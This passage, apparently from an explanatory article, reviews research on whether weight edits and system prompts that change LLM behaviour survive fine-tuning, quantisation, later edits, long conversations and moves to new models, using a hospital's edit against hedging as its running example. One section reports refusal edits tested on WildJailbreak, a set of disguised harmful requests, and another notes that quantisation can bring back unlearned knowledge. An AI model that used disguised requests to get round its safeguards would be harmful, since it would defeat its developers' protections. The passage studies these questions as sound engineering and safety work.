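The numerator multiplies the matching entries of the two matrices and adds the products. The reversal is 1 if training exactly cancels the edit and 0 if it moves the weights in an unrelated direction. Suppose an edit raises one weight by 0.10 and leaves another alone, and training then lowers the first by 0.0005 and raises the second by 0.08. The reversal is only 0.5%, but the change in the second weight could still cancel the edit's effect on the text.

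Across all 20 runs, training reversed 0.09% of an edit on average and 0.79% at most. For the brevity edit after SFT, the average was 0.04%. The weights didn't recover significantly more in runs where more of the behaviour returned.

Training changed the weights along the edited direction about 2.9 times as much as along a random one. But in the six runs where the comparison was possible, all of them for refusal, the cosine between this change and the original pattern of weights was only 0.071, so very little of the change restored what the edit had altered.

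Glass and colleagues conclude that the models developed other ways to produce the old behaviour. In the hospital's case, the edit might weaken ten heads that promote hedging, and training on hedged letters could then cause other heads to promote it. This would resemble self-repair but result from new training. Glass and colleagues didn't trace how the models produced the old behaviour after the edit. They measured only the matrices that held the edit, so the compensating changes could be elsewhere in the network, such as in the weights that determine where each head attends.

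This makes inspecting the weights a poor test of whether the edit has lasted. The hospital's ten heads could be almost unchanged since the engineer edited them, even if every answer hedges again. Repeating the same edit might not help either, if the hedging now comes from other components. Glass and colleagues suspect this kind of shift but didn't test for it, so an engineer would have to search for the components again.

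A sparse edit may be especially vulnerable to this kind of loss because it leaves so many other components that could take over. Research on the two main component-level methods hasn't settled whether this happens. Sun and colleagues report 12 additional sets of experiments on Steer2Edit, including larger models and a different judge, but none trains or compresses a model after editing it. In their main experiments, Kasliwal and colleagues test their refusal edits on new prompts and in combination, also without further training.

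### What happens to edited facts

Researchers have studied durability more closely for edits to facts. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, changed 50 facts that GPT-2 XL had learned well and compared how well these edits and 100 facts from the model's original training survived fine-tuning. They removed anything related to the edited facts from the fine-tuning data, so nothing in it directly contradicted the edits.

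The four kinds of further training were on web text, simple factual statements, classifying film reviews, and answering instructions. Editing had already lowered the model's recall of its original facts from 100% to about 80%, and recall stayed near 80% after all four. The edited facts generally survived less well, though this depended on both the editing method and the training. ROME and MEMIT did worst after web text, film reviews and instructions, but ROME did best after the factual statements, perhaps because they had the same format as its edits. MALMEN, which uses a second network to calculate the weight changes, was the most durable method overall. Its edits survived about as well as the original facts except after training on the factual statements.

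*Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study that covered 254 combinations of model, editing method and training. The table shows, in percent, how well 1,000 edited facts held up after training on common-sense questions. It gives a combined range of results for LoRA, the lighter form of training mentioned earlier, and its variant DoRA.

| Model and editing method | Before training | After LoRA or DoRA | After full fine-tuning |
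|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1 | 84.5–85.3 | 98.7 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.3 | 81.7–84.7 | 99.0 |
| GPT2-XL, MEMIT | 77.9 | 43.5–45.2 | 81.2 |
| GPT2-XL, AlphaEdit | 93.1 | 54.5–55.1 | 24.7 |
| Llama 2, MEMIT | 51.4 | 46.0–46.5 | 10.2 |
| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 93.2 | 50.5–51.5 | 24.4 |

Glass and colleagues chose full fine-tuning as a worst case because they assumed lighter methods would disturb an edit less. The assumption holds for Llama 2 but not for GPT-J, where full fine-tuning did almost no harm and the lighter methods erased about 15 points. Averaged across the three models and different numbers of edits, full fine-tuning removed 38% of the success score and the lighter methods removed about 29%, so a hospital that uses LoRA can't assume its edit will last.

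On Llama 2, AlphaEdit lost more than MEMIT after LoRA or DoRA, but it started much higher and still came out slightly ahead. Cheng and colleagues describe it as the more fragile of the two. They think its edits are easy to overwrite because AlphaEdit stores them in directions that the model's existing knowledge barely uses, so nothing is lost when training changes them. A hedging edit would have to use directions that are active in nearly every answer. That might protect it from accidental overwriting, but every hedged sentence in the training data could then push against it.

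MEND, an older method that also calculates edits with a second network, lost about 18 points after DoRA fine-tuning on each of four models, including Llama 3.1 8B. Losses were usually larger with more edits. On GPT-J, MEMIT lost about 10 points with 100 edits and about 30 with 10,000.

When training erased an edited fact, the model didn't always return to its original answer. In one example, an edit changed the answer from Paris to Philadelphia, and training then changed it to London. Similarly, a hedging edit that fails might leave the hospital with a style that neither the original model nor the edited one had. Edits can also hinder training. On average, models edited beforehand scored 6% to 15% lower on the new task, depending on the training method.

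### Freezing the edited layers

Keeping the edited layers fixed might protect an edit from being overwritten by later training. Wen and Zhang found that this worked for facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. When they edited the first layer and then trained only the layers after the 40th, edited facts survived as well as the original ones. They also edited layer 10 and trained five neighbouring layers at a time. These edits survived least well when the five trained layers were centred on layer 10.

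Cheng and colleagues conclude the opposite, that training only the unedited layers of Llama 2 erases more edits than training every layer. Their comparison may contain an error, because the scores they give for training every layer, 98% with 100 edits and 90.6% with 1,000, match those listed elsewhere in the paper for GPT2-XL. The scores listed for Llama 2 are 61% to 66% with 100 edits and 52% to 57% with 1,000. Training only the unedited layers left 72% and 60%, so if the Llama 2 scores are the right comparison, freezing the edited layers helped slightly.

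An engineer can easily freeze a sparse edit by reversing the kind of mask that Kasliwal and colleagues used, and training everything except the chosen heads. But freezing protects only the edited weights, and in Glass and colleagues' experiments the behaviour returned even though those weights barely moved back toward their old values. Freezing should therefore help when the new training data has nothing to do with hedging, but much less when it is full of hedges.

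### Storing the model at lower precision

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks Llama 3.1 8B from about 16 GB to about 4 GB, but it rounds every weight to one of 16 levels.

Suppose the levels are 0.01 apart. Raising a weight from 0.031 to 0.033 then has no effect, because both values round to 0.03. Raising a weight from 0.034 to 0.036 has five times the intended effect on its value, because the two round to 0.03 and 0.04. A change of 0.002 disappears in about four weights out of five and becomes five times as large in the rest. Across many weights, the edit keeps its average size but becomes much noisier. Setting a component to zero is safer, since common formats can store zero exactly.

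Unlearning trains a model to forget particular material. Zhiwei Zhang and others reported in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025) that quantisation can bring the forgotten knowledge back. Rounding would explain this if unlearning changes most weights by less than the distance between quantisation levels. Glass and colleagues cite the result and suggest that quantisation could also undo a behavioural edit, although they didn't test this.

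Activation steering seems to cope better with quantisation. *One Vector or Many?* (2026) tested steering against toxic text in Granite and Gemma models quantised to a 4-bit format (NF4) and an 8-bit format (INT8). The 4-bit format shifted the models' average activations by 7% to 11%, and the 8-bit format by 2% to 3%, but steering still worked in both. In 24 comparisons, steering settings fitted on the full-precision model did not perform significantly worse on the quantised model than settings refitted from scratch.

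Those experiments kept the steering changes separate from the rounded weights, but quantisation would round a stored edit along with the other weights. The results suggest that a direction for hedging would still mean roughly the same thing in a quantised model, but they don't show that a weight edit would survive rounding. The 4-bit format alone also made the unsteered Granite model 12% more toxic, so the hospital should compare its quantised, edited model with a quantised, unedited one.

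*Steering Under Compression* (2026) compares steering in quantised models after adjusting the strength in each until the change in behaviour is the same, which is fairer than using one strength for all. It reports that shortening a model's reasoning and lengthening it fail very differently. A successful test of shortening would therefore be little evidence about lengthening, and the same may apply to removing and adding hedges.

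Sparse edits have one clear advantage here because an engineer can quantise most of the model and leave the edited parts unquantised. The output matrices of ten heads in Llama 3.1 8B take up about 10 MB at 16 bits. If the software requires a layer's whole output matrix to have the same precision, and the heads are in ten different layers, the total is still only about 336 MB. With an edit spread over every layer, leaving the edited parts unquantised would give up most of the memory saving.

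### Adding a second edit

The hospital might edit the model's hedging in March and its formality in June. The second edit can undo part of the first, just as two edits made at the same time can interfere with each other.

Suppose a head writes 4 units toward hedging and the first edit halves that to 2. The second edit doubles what the head writes toward formal wording, and the cosine between the two directions is 0.4. The 2 units of hedging have a component of $2 \times 0.4 = 0.8$ units toward formality. Doubling that component adds 0.8 units toward formality, which in turn adds $0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.32$ units toward hedging. The head now writes 2.32 units toward hedging, so 1.68 units of the first edit's 2-unit reduction remain, or 84%. The full reduction would remain if the two directions were at right angles.

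The nearest direct evidence comes from Kasliwal and colleagues, whose merged refusal edits kept most of their separate effects, though each was at half strength. ROME's collapse after 25 edits to GPT-2 XL shows that small losses can accumulate. The hospital should repeat its hedging test after every later edit, including edits unrelated to style.

Prompts can have the same problem. Staff may add a line asking for a formal tone without noticing that it brings back phrases like "it would appear that". They can restore the old behaviour immediately by deleting the line, but undoing an edit requires a copy of the earlier weights or an exact record of the change.

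### Long conversations

A system prompt stays at the top of a conversation while the text below it grows. Attention heads average over the tokens they read, so the prompt's share of their attention may shrink. If every token had equal weight, a 150-token instruction would have a 7.5% share at 2,000 tokens and 0.75% at 20,000. Real heads don't weight tokens equally, and chat models learn to prioritize instructions, so the instruction's effect needn't shrink nearly this fast. Gradual loss of an instruction's effect is called instruction drift.

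A weight edit doesn't lose influence in this way, because it acts at every token where its components are active. But the edited model's behavior can still drift. A model tends to continue in the style of the text in its context, so twenty pages of heavily hedged patient notes could pull an edited model back toward hedging, just as they could a prompted one. If the model's own earlier answers are direct, though, they serve as examples and may help an instruction last.

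Nearly all the experiments described so far use one question and one answer, so they can't show whether edits or prompts drift more. The hospital could measure this itself by placing the same questions at the first, tenth and twentieth turns of realistic conversations. At turn $t$, the share of the effect that remains is

$$D(t) = \frac{H_0(t) - H(t)}{H_0(1) - H(1)},$$

where $H$ is the number of hedges per 100 words from the edited or prompted model and $H_0$ is the number from the original model at the same turn.

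Suppose the original model writes 4 hedges per 100 words at the first turn and the prompted model writes 2. At the twentieth turn, the original model writes 5 and the prompted model writes 4. The instruction has kept half its effect, since $(5-4)/(4-2) = 0.5$. Without the original model's twentieth-turn rate for comparison, the prompted model's rise from 2 to 4 would make it look as if the instruction had stopped working.

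The test should also include a version that repeats the instruction just before the latest question. If that restores the effect, the hospital can correct drift with a few extra tokens and has little reason to edit the model.

### Users who ask for the opposite

Kasliwal and colleagues tested their edits on WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B refused 32% of them before editing and between 53% and 92% afterwards, depending on the category the edit targeted. Gemma 3 4B refused none before and between 33% and 89% afterwards. Although the edits came from plainly worded requests, they also made the models refuse more requests worded to defeat their safeguards.

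A hospital that makes its model hedge less still wants the model to comply when a doctor writes "List every uncertainty in this diagnosis". An instruction to hedge less can include an exception, such as "unless the user asks for caveats". A fixed edit has no such exception, although it doesn't prevent the model from following the doctor's request.

The form of the edit affects how much hedging the doctor gets on request. Suppose a head normally pushes 3 units toward hedging and the doctor's request raises this to 6. Halving the head's output reduces these to 1.5 and 3, so the request only restores the original model's normal level of caution. Subtracting a constant 1.5 units leaves 1.5 and 4.5. Both edits reduce the head's push equally in ordinary answers, but subtraction preserves the full 3 units that the request adds.

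The brevity edit also scales a signal that is already present, but amplifies it instead of weakening it. It shortened answers by 44% even though the prompt had already asked for short ones. A scaling edit that weakens the signal for caution could similarly weaken the effect of the doctor's request for caveats. The test set should therefore include such requests, worded identically for the edited, prompted and original models.

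### Moving to a new model

A prompt is ordinary text, so the hospital can copy it to a new model in seconds, but it may not have the same effect there. Genadi and colleagues tested a system prompt that reduced sycophancy in Llama 3.2 but not in Gemma 3, so the hospital might have to rewrite its instruction for a new model.

An edit usually can't be copied to a new model. The new model may have vectors of a different length, and head 5 of layer 20 in one model has no counterpart in another. But if the new model has the same layout and was trained from the same base, developers could add the stored weight difference to it. The edit would then be useful only if the edited components still had the same function.

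The hospital can reuse the brevity procedure. Glass and colleagues applied it to all five models, and it shortened answers by 35% to 50%. The results were this consistent partly because the researchers selected for a cut of more than 35%. The edits' durability varied far more between models, so a new model needs its own durability test even if the procedure works on the first attempt.

Repeating the editing procedure may not take much computing. Sun and colleagues report that their full search for Steer2Edit settings takes minutes per model. The search must be redone, though, because the best settings vary between models. For truthfulness, they narrowed the penalty on head edits to between 0.30 and 0.50 in Gemma-2-2B and between 0.10 and 0.14 in LLaMA-3-8B.

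The hospital can reuse its labelled answers in the new search, since the new model can process text that the old one wrote. But if the new model hedges in different phrases or places, staff will need to label some of its answers too. Before doing either, they should test the new model without any edit or instruction, in case it no longer hedges too much.
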